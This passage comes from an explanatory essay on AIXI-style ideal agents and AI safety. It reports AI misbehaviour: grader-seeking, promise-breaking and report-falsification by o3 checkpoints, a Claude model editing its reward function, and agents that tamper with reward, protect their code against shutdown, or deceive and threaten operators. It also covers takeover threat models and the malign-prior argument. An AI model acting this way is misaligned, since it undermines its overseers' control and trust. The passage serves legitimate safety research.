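Measures that count computation would penalise AIXItl for its running time, but not for what an opponent could learn from the heat it gives off. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, go further and define a measure for agents that the environment computes and can modify. In their most extreme version, the agent is just a collection of bits on the environment's tape. In their paper on embeddedness, Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they aren't convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence, because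 it assumes so little.

### Two ideal agents in one world

AIXI considers only semicomputable environments. Its own behaviour isn't semicomputable, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains another AIXI. AIXItl has a similar problem on a finite scale, because it runs for far longer than any program it considers.

Bensinger concludes that two identical AIXIs could never fully understand each other, and that neither could learn about itself by watching its twin. His fictional defender of AIXI replies that a brain can think about a galaxy without being as complex as one. An AIXI could learn a good deal about its twin's habits, but the regret bound guarantees accurate predictions only if some hypothesis in the mixture describes the world correctly, and none correctly describes a world that contains another AIXI.

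In 2015, researchers at MIRI found a way to include such agents. A *reflective oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Does this program print a 1 with probability above p?", even when the program can itself consult the oracle. A program could ask whether its own probability of printing a 1 is above 1/2 and then do the opposite of what the answer predicts, which would make any fixed answer wrong. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random when the probability is exactly p. If it answers yes half the time, this program prints a 1 half the time, so the probability is exactly 1/2 and the random answers are consistent.

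If AIXI and its environments can all consult such an oracle, AIXI's hypotheses include worlds that contain other AIXIs. Wyeth and Hutter think this approach is excellent and perhaps underrated. One reflective oracle is limit-computable, so a randomised program can approximate the resulting agent. No one has proved as good a result for the original AIXI. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, and it isn't clear how it would treat improvements to itself. There is also no standard reflective oracle, so anyone who uses this ideal has to choose an oracle as well as a reference machine.

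Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It predicts what it will do later and chooses the best next action given that prediction, instead of searching the whole tree of possible futures.

The agent's predictions about its own future actions affect what it does now. In the example with two levers and four pulls, trying the right lever first is worth 2.125, but only if the agent later acts on what it learns. If it expects to go back to the left lever whatever happens, trying the right one is worth only 1.75, less than the 2 it can get from the left lever, so it has no reason to try the right one. Catt and colleagues therefore had to assume that an optimal policy is among those the agent considers. Reflective oracles are one way to satisfy this assumption.

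### Actions as part of the data

A more direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to treat actions and percepts as a single sequence and predict all of it with Solomonoff induction. Researchers had usually assumed without proof that this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI, and their 2025 paper gives the first detailed analysis.

Joint AIXI learns from its own choices. Suppose it considers two hypotheses. One, with a weight of 1/4, says that the right-hand lever gives a reward and that the agent is 90% likely to pull it. The other, with a weight of 3/4, says that this lever never gives a reward and that the agent is only 10% likely to pull it. When the agent chooses the right-hand lever, its probability that the lever gives a reward rises from 25% to 75%, before any reward arrives. For ordinary AIXI, the probability would stay at 25%, because its own actions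 don't change the weights.

The main negative result concerns an environment that returns each action as the next percept. Ordinary AIXI's mixture learns this rule quickly, whatever the actions. On some action sequences, however, joint AIXI's mixture has a total log loss in predicting these percepts that grows without limit, even though a one-line program would have zero log loss. The regret bound therefore doesn't carry over to the percepts.

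Wyeth and Hutter prove that if the forecasts are rescaled to remove the missing probability, the mixture eventually predicts any deterministic environment correctly, even if an adversary picks the actions. They don't know how quickly it learns, or whether anything similar holds for noisy environments.

The negative result doesn't prove that joint AIXI behaves badly. The sequences that cause trouble are uncomputable, and joint AIXI might never choose one. Wyeth and Hutter considered the worst case because they had no better way to describe the agent's actions, which don't come from any hypothesis in its mixture.

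### Predicting oneself and others

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which Alexander Meulemans, Hutter and colleagues published in November 2025, builds a larger theory on the same idea. The agent's hypotheses are *universes*, each describing both the agent, including how it learns, and its environment. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, and reweights the universes after seeing both.

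What it does is therefore evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two copies of an AI system play a prisoner's dilemma with these rewards:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 4 | 1 |

Standard game theory recommends defecting, which earns one more than cooperating whatever the other copy does. An embedded agent takes into account that its copy will probably make the same choice. If the probability that they choose alike is p, the agent expects 3p from cooperating and 4 − 3p from defecting, so it cooperates if p is above two thirds. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory, because the agent treats each action as evidence about the world and picks the one with the highest expected payoff given that evidence.

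The paper argues that this assumption follows from a preference for short programs. If describing an agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents takes about 2,000, while describing two copies takes only slightly more than 1,000. Universes with similar agents therefore get far more weight. The paper proves that under a prior of this kind, an agent's policy always shares some information with the rest of its universe. It adds that AI systems may resemble each other because they come from the same base model or have found similar solutions to the same task.

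The paper defines two kinds of equilibrium:

- In an *embedded equilibrium*, every agent's policy is the best one given how similar the agents really are. This is the counterpart of the Nash equilibrium in ordinary game theory.
- In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, every agent's policy is the best one given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about itself and how its actions are related to those of others.

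The main theorem is that embedded agents come arbitrarily close to a subjective equilibrium if the true universe is among their hypotheses. Reflective oracles allow a mixture that includes every computable universe to meet that condition. Each agent can then predict others that are predicting it, without an endless regress.

The paper suggests that these agents could set a gold standard for learning among other agents. As a model of prediction in a shared world, the theory is a clear advance on AIXI, which can't represent a world that contains an agent as capable as itself. The theory's agents also resemble language models used as agents in that both learn to predict actions as well as observations.

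It doesn't yet provide a scale, though. A subjective equilibrium only requires agents to act well given their own beliefs. Suppose both copies always defect, and each believes that if it cooperated, the other would cooperate only 30% of the time. Each then expects 0.9 from cooperating and gets 1 from defecting, so neither tries it, although cooperating would earn them 3 each. This is the same problem as the untried lever, with another agent in place of the machine.

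An embedded agent's performance also depends on which other agents are in its universe, so a tester would have to choose those agents before scoring any of them. Like AIXI, these agents have unlimited computing power, so this ideal is no better for measuring how much energy an agent uses to think or what its thinking reveals through heat.

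## Forecasting reward-seeking from ideal agents

Many forecasts about powerful AI systems rest on an argument of this form:

1. An ideal agent does X.
2. As real systems become more capable, they approach the ideal agent.
3. Capable systems will therefore tend to do X.

The behavior that safety researchers discuss most is an agent taking control of the source of its own reward. Hutter once thought that a robot controlled by AIXI probably wouldn't do this, but in 2022 he co-wrote a paper arguing that a sufficiently advanced agent would, and that people would die as a result.

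### Exploratory engineering

Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, defend this way of reasoning by comparing it with successes in physics. "Exploratory engineering" is Eric Drexler's name for the study of devices that known physics allows but nobody can build yet. In 1959, Richard Feynman argued from the laws of physics that someone could write the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin. In 2007, Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an area smaller than a pinhead. Scientists also worked out much of the theory of spaceflight before anyone launched a spacecraft.

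Muehlhauser and Hibbard want to derive the behaviour of future AI agents from their mathematical structure in the same way. Testing can't replace this because it requires an existing system. AIXI is uncomputable, so they use finite variants, which are enough because the results they discuss don't depend on infinite computation. They accept that these models may never lead to useful designs, but expect the models to expose safety problems early. Their precedent is Butler Lampson's 1973 work on how to stop a program from leaking data, which prompted further research in computer security.

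The comparison with physics supports a weaker conclusion than step 3. Feynman showed that tiny writing was possible, not that anyone would produce it. Showing that a problem is possible is enough to justify studying it, which is mostly what Muehlhauser and Hibbard want. To forecast reward-seeking, we also need a reason to think that real systems will do what the ideal agent does.

### The delusion box

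Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) makes the earliest detailed argument about reward. It describes an AIXI-like agent with a "delusion box" between the world and its senses. With each action, the agent can send the box a small program that rewrites the next observation, including the reward.

Suppose the agent assigns probability P to the box existing and expects an average reward of r per cycle if the box exists but goes unused. Using the box to set the reward to 1 gives an expected reward of at least P per cycle. Leaving it alone gives at most P × r + (1 − P), since the agent can get at most full reward in a world without the box. The agent therefore uses the box once P is above 1/(2 − r). This threshold is 67% if r is 0.5 and 91% if r is 0.9.

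Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to become this confident, which isn't guaranteed because AIXI sometimes stops exploring too early. They also describe their results as statements backed by arguments, not as theorems.

They compare four agents that differ in what they maximise:

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | Reward | Sets its reward to 1 |
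| Goal seeker | Reaching a goal, judged by its observations | Shows itself the goal |
| Prediction seeker | Correct predictions | Shows itself something easy to predict |
| Knowledge seeker | Information about its environment | Mostly leaves it alone, because fake observations teach it nothing |

Next, they let the environment change the agent's code. In a simplified case, the code can only be the original or a "simpleton" that always gets a reward of zero. The reinforcement learner can use the box to guarantee itself a reward of 1 for as long as its original code is intact. It then maximises reward by protecting that code, so it behaves as if its only goal were to survive.

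Daniel Dewey argued in the same year that AIXI-like agents will find and modify whatever produces their rewards. In Muehlhauser and Hibbard's account of the argument, an agent that depends on people for reward will try to replace them with a more reliable mechanism. They also report that Hibbard showed in 2012 how to avoid the problem by defining an agent's goal in terms of its own model of the world instead of a reward.

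An ideal agent that seeks reward uses the delusion box, but one that seeks knowledge doesn't. Step 2 therefore has to specify which kind of ideal agent real systems are approaching.

### Cohen's six assumptions

Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne gave the most explicit version of the argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, they conclude that such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

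A hypothetical robot keeps a warehouse tidy. Every hour, a supervisor rates the warehouse from 0 to 1, and a computer stores the rating in a memory cell that the robot reads as its reward. Everything the robot has seen is consistent with its reward depending on either the supervisor's rating or the number in the cell. The robot can find out which by overwriting the cell once.

Suppose the ratings average 0.8, the robot has 1,000 hours left, and it loses one hour's reward if the test fails. Without the test, it expects a total reward of 800. With the test, it gets 1,000 if the cell determines its reward and 799.2 if it doesn't. The test is therefore worthwhile if the robot thinks there is more than a 0.4% chance that the cell determines its reward. Once the robot learned that it could set its own reward, it would have a reason to stop anyone from interfering with the cell, and more energy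 and equipment would always make the cell a little safer.

The argument depends on six assumptions, which Cohen defends in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. For each assumption, he estimates the probability that it fails for a given share of the advanced agents run by people who aren't trying to avoid the problem. His estimates are deliberately optimistic, and for three of the assumptions they are lower for larger shares.

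| Assumption | Chance that it fails | For at least this share of agents |
|---|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do | 10% | 5% |
| It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts on them rationally | 40% | 40% |
| It has no large bias against the hypothesis that the physical signal is what counts | 25% | 35% |
| Testing that hypothesis is cheap | 30% | 30% |
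| A feat is probably possible for an agent with enough available actions if no theoretical argument could rule it out | 15% | 10% |
| An advanced agent can beat a weaker opponent if winning is possible | 5% | 1% |

Cohen argues that an AI therapist could hardly outperform a human one without being at least as good at forming hypotheses about what causes a patient's depression. This is reasonable for therapy, but critics doubt that a trained system would form hypotheses about its reward at all, because it may not be trying to get reward.

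Developers often keep a model close to human behaviour during reinforcement learning, which could accidentally break the assumption that the model learns rationally. Cohen expects this practice to become much less useful as systems surpass people.

**No large bias.** Cohen concedes that an agent that has only seen chessboards would probably believe reward comes from winning at chess, because it would take a much longer program to also describe the computer that runs the game and the memory cell that records the result. But he expects most economically useful agents to model the real world, where the extra description is short.

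How short the hypothesis about the cell must be for the agent to test it depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Under a universal prior, the warehouse robot runs its test only if this hypothesis is at most seven bits longer than the one about the supervisor. With a million hours left, the limit is 17 bits. Changing the reference machine can easily change the difference in length by that much, so the definition of AIXI doesn't determine whether the robot tampers with the cell.

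Cohen adds that dismissing such a hypothesis without evidence would be dogmatic, and that dogmatism generally makes an agent less competent. However, a bias against this one hypothesis would not hurt performance on any task where the supervisor's opinion and the cell agree, so developers would have no reason to notice it or train it away.

A robot with only three hours left should test that hypothesis by overwriting the cell only if it gives the hypothesis a probability above 57%. Short planning horizons therefore weaken the argument, as Cohen acknowledges, but he expects many developers to want agents that plan far ahead. Supervision also increases the expected loss from testing. A 5% chance that the test gets the robot shut down raises the 0.4% threshold to 21%. Cohen replies that anyone who relies on this must show that *every* possible test has a large expected loss. He adds that an advanced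 agent would be good at finding tests that avoid this.

**Possible feats.** Cohen's own counterexample is a design that seals the agent and its human operator in a room until the task is over, with tripwires that end the session if anything threatens the seal. There might then be a theoretical argument that the agent can't interfere with its reward. He doubts that many developers would take these precautions unless the law required it.

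The assumption that the AI would beat weaker opponents is close to a definition, because Cohen is writing about AI that could take over the world if it tried. He makes no claim about when such systems will exist.

Broken assumptions keep everyone safe only if *every* dangerous agent violates at least one of them. Failures covering 40%, 35% and 30% of agents would together cover all of them only if the failures hardly overlapped. Cohen puts the chance of full coverage at 10%. He adds 48% for people preventing the deployment of such agents and 3% for nobody being careless, which gives at most a 61% chance of survival and at least a 39% chance of catastrophe. These numbers are personal judgements, and no theorem about AIXI supports them. They also apply only to agents that plan to get reward over the long term, and the main dispute is whether training produces such agents.

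### What reward does in training

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training an agent with reward generally doesn't make it seek reward. AIXI observes its reward and plans to get more, but a neural network may never observe the reward used to train it. During training, an algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network's parameters, which makes the rewarded behaviour more likely in similar situations.

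Turner imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Pressing the button strengthens whatever processing led to that action, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it has no obvious reason to press the button, because training has never reinforced thoughts about it.

By a "reward optimizer", he means an agent that reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. He gives several reasons not to expect one:

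- Selecting for reward also selects equally for everything that reliably goes with it. If the robot gets a reward exactly when trash lands in the can, a robot that wants tidy rooms does as well in training as one that wants reward. Evolution selected for passing on genes, but people mostly pursue other things.
- The theorems by which learning algorithms find the most rewarding policy need the agent to try everything. They would imply that any learner ends up crossing the world for cocaine. A real robot that never tries the button never has pressing it reinforced.
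- A robot that wants trash put away can foresee that pressing the button would change what it wants. It would therefore avoid pressing it, much as people avoid addictive drugs.

Turner agrees that AIXI would kill people and then control its reward forever. He considers this irrelevant to real systems because he knows of no kind of intelligence trained by reinforcement learning that approaches AIXI in the limit.

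In 2023, Turner added that his essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which include the widely used PPO algorithm. A reader's question, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, mentions a counterargument by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. In the essay, Turner also allows that training on many different tasks might reinforce thinking about reward, since the tasks have reward in common.

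Cohen's answer builds on that last possibility. Suppose a system is given one unfamiliar video game after another and plays each 50 times. To do well, it has to work out what produces points in each new game and then do that, which Cohen argues is the same as deliberately pursuing reward. A system that has learned this strategy in new settings should at least consider it elsewhere, and would find that it works there too.

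This is a good argument that general systems need the ability to look for the source of reward, but it is less convincing about what they will do with that ability. A person can work out how an unfamiliar game is scored to learn what the game is about, without wanting to hack the scoreboard.

Cohen also rejects the comparison with people. He thinks Turner's view treats humans as pure reinforcement learners, although many human desires, such as sexual attraction, are innate. If he is right, people's lack of interest in stimulating their own reward circuits is weak evidence about a system that gets all its goals from reward. But language models aren't pure reinforcement learners either, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing before reinforcement learning begins.

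### A goal that comes with the definition

A commenter on Wyeth's essay *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* raises a related objection, that AIXI can't show how training instils a goal because AIXI's goal is part of its definition. The commenter calls AIXI blind to "inner alignment", the problem of getting a trained system to adopt the goal it was trained on.

Wyeth replies that AIXI's situation is closer to training than it looks. AIXI always maximises reward, but it has to learn where reward comes from. If its prior gives too much weight to a false hypothesis about this, it may behave much as if it were pursuing the wrong goal. Wyeth admits this differs from what might go wrong in a neural network, where we can't be sure the system is trying to get reward at all.

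He then considers how a trained system might stop pursuing reward:

- Deployment might differ so much from training that the learned goal no longer makes sense.
- A system that became superintelligent might reflect on itself and stop caring about reward.
- It might have wanted something else all along, which coincided with reward until circumstances changed.

Discussions with Cohen made Wyeth less worried about the last two. Developers reward a system across a very wide range of tasks and several stages of training, which have only reward in common. Wyeth argues that neural networks matter because they generalise well. If a system's goal changed at the start of a new year, its abilities would probably break down too. Systems that generalise well should therefore come to resemble AIXI and pursue reward. Cohen also doubts that inner misalignment is likely to be a problem for highly advanced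 agents.

The argument works against arbitrary goals, such as "get reward until 2027", but is much weaker against sensible ones, such as "do what the user asked". That goal also applies across many tasks, and a system with it could generalise perfectly well. The system would behave differently from a reward-seeker only where the grader and the user disagree. In those cases, training favours the reward-seeker, so how often graders make mistakes may matter more than how many tasks there are.

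Wyeth also expects the gap between AIXI and trained systems to shrink because companies want models that keep learning during long tasks. Today's models generally don't receive rewards while people use them, but developers might start updating a model many times during one task or showing it its reward.

### Two meanings of convergence

AIXI Labs, a safety organisation whose team includes Wyeth and Ebtekar, states step 2 almost word for word in its announcement. The team believes that reinforcement learning agents that keep learning over long periods converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. It says this claim needs to be made more rigorous, and it is unsure how closely or by what path agents converge. Its open questions include how limits on computation affect the preference for simplicity, and how to model agents that are part of their environment.

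A critic replied in July 2026 that two claims are easy to confuse here:

1. One can define a sequence of agents that converges to something like AIXI.
2. The systems that companies train by popular methods converge to something like AIXI as they improve.

The critic finds the first plausible and sees little reason to believe the second.

Some computable agents do approach AIXI, such as AIXItl as its limits on computation time and program length grow. But one could also define a sequence of ever better approximations to Ring and Orseau's knowledge seeker, which mostly avoids the delusion box. Since both sequences can be defined, the existence of either is no evidence about which kind of agent today's training leads to.

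The critic doubts the second claim mainly because reward means something different in practice. In AIXI's formula, reward is the quantity to maximise, whereas developers use it to signal what they want. Teachers use marks in a similar way, and a student who steals the answer key gets high marks without learning what the teacher wanted to teach.

On this view, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's proof is correct but addresses the wrong problem. Their agents ignore the message in the reward because the problem doesn't require the reward to contain one. Developers have settled on a method that conveys the message fairly well. They first train a model on human writing, which makes its generalisation easier to predict, and then use reinforcement learning in short episodes, which are relatively easy to judge, with a fairly secure reward channel. The critic expects developers to move to longer tasks only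 if the method still conveys the message.

The critic would rather model the problem as an *assistance game*, in which an agent treats a person's behaviour as evidence of what that person wants. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne considered such games and found a similar danger. The critic objects that they combined an agent of unlimited ability with a very crude signal from the human, and that they ranked hypotheses by analogy with AIXI, which doesn't solve assistance games. More persuasive evidence would be a series of agents that improve at assistance games until one suddenly starts ignoring the signal.

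This is a serious challenge to step 2, because companies do abandon training methods that produce useless systems. But a company can only select for systems that *appear* to understand the signal. A system that does whatever the grader approves of would pass as long as the grader approved of the right things.

Some of AIXI Labs' claims do not depend on convergence. Wyeth provisionally holds that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to include the problems of aligning superintelligence. The organisation also plans to test its conclusions on agents built from language models.

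### Do trained models pursue reward?

People use the term "reward hacking" for several behaviours. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines wireheading as the special case in which an agent tampers with the channel that delivers its reward. Better-designed rewards can fix ordinary reward hacking, such as writing code that passes faulty tests. Preventing wireheading, such as the use of a delusion box, requires a system that can't gain control of its reward.

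Wireheading has been rare in experiments. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) trained a Claude model in a way designed to lead it gradually towards editing its own reward function. The model edited it in 8 of 33,000 trials (0.02%). Turner considers this evidence for his view.

Seeking a grader's approval without tampering is harder to detect, because a model that wants approval and one that wants to help behave identically whenever the grader rewards helping. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believe about their graders:

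1. Write thousands of fake articles, memos and textbooks describing a world in which the grader prefers one style of code and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. Train one copy of a model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same tasks, without mentioning the preferences.
4. Measure how much more often the model uses a style when it believes the grader prefers it.

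Putting the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but models often recognise such prompts as tests. The opposing party is necessary because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too.

They applied the method to four saved versions (checkpoints) of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run for capabilities, with no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each, covering three choices of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, copies of later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader. Preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the models weren't just becoming more responsive to authority. The increase was clear on short programming problems, but results were mixed on a set of more realistic coding tasks.

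Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader wanted.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
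|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke promises at close to the 87% rate before it had seen any of the documents, so they didn't teach it to do so. The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour. A second test, in which the model can falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

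To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, because the original model already favoured the grader. This is plausible, but the method may still exaggerate the grader's influence.

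They also tested models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points in the original to 15 in the cheating version.

Reinforcement learning made o3 more inclined to follow what it believed the grader wanted, even against the known wishes of its developers. These results favour Wyeth and Cohen on this point over Turner, who had expected reward to be at most a secondary motive. They also cast doubt on the view that current methods solve the signalling problem, although safety training might have changed the results.

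Turner has since given up one of his arguments, that a system would form other goals before it learned what reward was. Language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning starts, so training can reinforce thoughts about reward from the beginning. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

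The o3 results don't refute that prediction, but they include cases where a model gave up its task to do what it believed the grader rewarded. In the promise test, the late checkpoint usually kept its promise and left the task unfinished when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers' shorter account of the study, includes a similar case among its selected examples. When a user asks a late checkpoint for a random odd number but a stray block of data indicates that a grader rewards even ones, the model answers 4.

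Turner would count a system as a reward optimizer only if it made choices like these more than 70% of the time across many kinds of task and also tried to influence the reward signal itself. The o3 study didn't test whether the model would take control of its grader, which is what Ring and Orseau's agent does with the delusion box and what Cohen, Hutter and Osborne predict. The evidence so far therefore supports the forecast that more reinforcement learning can produce systems that work for the grader's approval, but not yet that these systems will take control of the grader.

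## Hostile hypotheses and safety guarantees proved for ideal agents

A real system could seek reward without anything like AIXI's computing power. Another danger comes from the universal prior, because some of its programs might contain intelligent beings who deliberately output false predictions. Cohen and others have designed variants of AIXI and proved that they avoid certain kinds of harm. This danger and these safeguards both concern agents that nobody can run, so someone has to show that they carry over to systems people can build.

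### Universes inside short programs

In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior may be "malign". Mark Xu later expanded the argument with examples in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Suppose someone uses Solomonoff induction to predict a camera's data, and an important decision depends on the forecast.

1. Some short programs simulate an entire universe with simple physical laws. Intelligent life may evolve in some of these universes and last for a very long time.
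2. The inhabitants discover how simple their physics is. They suspect that somebody elsewhere is making forecasts with a prior that includes their universe.
3. If they care about what happens elsewhere, they try to control what their program prints. They don't know which part of their universe it prints, so they try many possibilities, such as star-sized patterns of matter or collisions of unprecedented energy.
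4. They work out which predictors are likely to face important decisions, and print the data that those predictors will see.
5. Where they guess correctly, their program predicts the camera perfectly and keeps its weight.
6. Just before the decision, they print a false prediction that leads to the outcome they want.

The hostile program competes with an honest program that simulates our universe and reads off the camera's data. If the honest program takes 800 bits, half of them to locate the camera, and the hostile one takes 790, the hostile program has 1,024 times the weight. This ratio stays the same as long as both predict perfectly. When the hostile program then makes a false forecast, the ideal predictor gives that forecast a probability of 99.9%.

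The regret bound permits this. The false forecast adds ten bits to the ideal predictor's loss and eliminates the hostile program, but a bound of 800 bits allows 80 such errors, which can come at any time. Acting on even one of these forecasts could be disastrous, though each adds little to the predictor's loss.

### Can the inhabitants control the output?

The numbers in that example are invented, and nobody has proved that hostile programs are shorter than honest ones. Cohen doubts that they are. In *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, he points out that the inhabitants can never see what their program prints. In his example, the machine has 80 output instructions, each of which might print a 0, print a 1 or do nothing. That leaves 3⁸⁰ possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty that no experiment inside the universe can reduce. Cohen thinks sensible beings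 wouldn't put much effort into a blind guess. If they believed somebody was simulating them, most would also want the simulation to continue, and a false prediction might end it.

Christiano replied that the camera has the same disadvantage, since the people who built it didn't know the output rule either. The inhabitants at least try to be noticed, and they can aim at many output rules at once. Even a civilisation with only a 1% chance of making the attempt lowers its program's weight by just 7 bits.

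Cohen also suggested that a short program could search for important data streams without any inhabitants who could falsify the result. He very tentatively estimated that this search rule and one that looks for the inhabitants' messages are within 8 to 15 bits of each other. Changing the reference machine could easily reverse a gap of that size, so hostile programs may dominate some universal priors but not others.

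Christiano expects many people to object to a different step. Nobody runs all these programs, so the inhabitants can influence a predictor only if it reasons about what they would do. Whether that gives them any reason to act depends on the correct theory of rational choice, and Christiano accepts that the argument fails if no one in these universes treats such influence as a reason to act. The dispute has continued for years. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* describes the argument as so puzzling that either the writer has misunderstood it or its critics have overlooked a basic problem.

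### Wyeth's change of mind

Wyeth was also sceptical at first. He reasoned that if the ideal predictor concludes that it may be in a simulation, we should take that possibility seriously too, and that this isn't really an attack. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he explains how conversations at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University partly changed his mind.

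His reason is that the prior in Solomonoff induction doesn't include the information that the predictor runs on a computer, so it doesn't particularly favor data from a robot's camera over data from the middle of a star. The honest program therefore needs extra bits to specify a device that an intelligent being uses. Wyeth calls our universe Predictoria and the hostile one Adversaria. Adversaria's inhabitants want to influence only decision-makers, so a program that simulates them needs few of these extra bits. It has to describe Adversaria's physics instead, and Wyeth can't tell which description is longer.

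He argues that running a trillion simulations of Predictoria does not give Adversaria a trillionfold advantage, because a program needs about 40 extra bits to pick out one simulation among a trillion, which cancels the gain.

Adversaria also needs simple physics, a lot of computing power, and intelligent life that evolves fairly early, because specifying a very late time takes more bits. Its inhabitants must care about other universes and may have to coordinate with rivals who want different false predictions.

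Evidence also accumulates against the hypothesis. A hostile program has to specify when it will make its false prediction, and descriptions of 20 bits or fewer can specify at most about two million moments, or 0.2% of a billion. Each moment that passes without an intervention rules out the programs that predicted one then. Wyeth concludes that the predictor would eventually learn that nobody intervenes, though the possibility of Adversaria might influence its predictions for many years, especially around important decisions. He guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign "in practice".

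### What remains when computation is limited

No real system uses the exact universal prior. A limit on running time excludes the programs Christiano describes, which may have to simulate billions of years before they output anything useful. It also excludes a faithful simulation of our universe, so the best remaining programs would have to use shortcuts to predict.

One of Wyeth's readers prefers this limited version, which still has a regret bound within its limits. Another replied that the bound doesn't rule out a program that predicts well but has its own goals. Such a program could be accurate for years and make errors only when they would help it most. A good general predictor can have a shorter description than the world it predicts, so the program wouldn't need to contain a universe.

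Li and Teng's theorem implies that a low average loss doesn't rule out rare but decisive failures, and this could be true of a trained network. But Christiano's argument gives no reason to expect training to produce such failures, because it depends on a weighting of programs that may not apply to training.

Christiano had another route in mind, in which a capable system might reason about the universal prior without running its programs, and then act on what it thought the inhabitants of other universes wanted. The system's beliefs would then matter more than the prior built into its architecture. Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case* that Solomonoff induction isn't essential to the argument, which can be made more generally. If so, using another prior wouldn't necessarily remove the danger.

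### BoMAI and the sealed room

Cohen argued that advanced agents would take control of their reward, but allowed an exception for an agent sealed in a room with its operator. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) describe the design in detail in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* and call the agent BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence.

1. BoMAI prints text on a screen. The operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1.
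2. BoMAI maximises only the reward in the current episode, which has a time limit.
3. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining rewards are zero.
4. Nothing BoMAI does can affect the outside world until the operator leaves. By then, it has received all the reward it was trying to get.

An agent that understood this arrangement would have no use for power outside the room. But BoMAI has to learn how its world works and might get it wrong. Like the warehouse robot, it might suspect that its reward depends on the number in a memory cell, even after the episode ends. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes the number.

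Its prior therefore penalises memory use. A model of the world may use only a limited number of memory cells to predict the rewards in an episode, and each cell multiplies the model's weight by β, a number between 0 and 1. Between episodes, the model can use unlimited memory without penalty. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens can postpone all calculations about it until then. A model in which outside events affect the current rewards must track those events during the episode. If that takes 200 extra cells and β is 0.9, the model's weight falls by a factor of more than a billion.

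The safety proof has four steps:

1. BoMAI's most probable model eventually becomes accurate about the consequences of what BoMAI actually does.
2. By assumption, any sufficiently accurate model that makes outside interference worthwhile needs more memory than the true model.
3. If β is small enough, BoMAI will very probably stop using models that need more memory than the true one.
4. From some episode on, it will therefore very probably use only models that give it no reason to interfere outside.

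The probability of this outcome approaches one as β approaches zero. BoMAI also learns to earn at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions during some episodes. BoMAI calls on the mentor less often as it expects to learn less, so these episodes become rare.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Cohen and colleagues support it with their finding that the better agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments. That fits the assumption, but it doesn't test whether a false belief about a single memory cell takes more memory than a true one.

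A small β also penalizes the true model more heavily. If that model needs a million cells, reducing β from 1/2 to 1/1,024 raises its penalty from a million bits to ten million, and BoMAI may then need far more experience to find it.

Even if BoMAI is harmless outside the room, it has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. It might also threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this extremely dangerous, since the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving.

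Their theorem gives no date by which BoMAI becomes safe. They argue informally that, during the period before it does, BoMAI would learn early that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. This is plausible, but it isn't a proof, and that period is the most dangerous one.

### Agents that expect the worst

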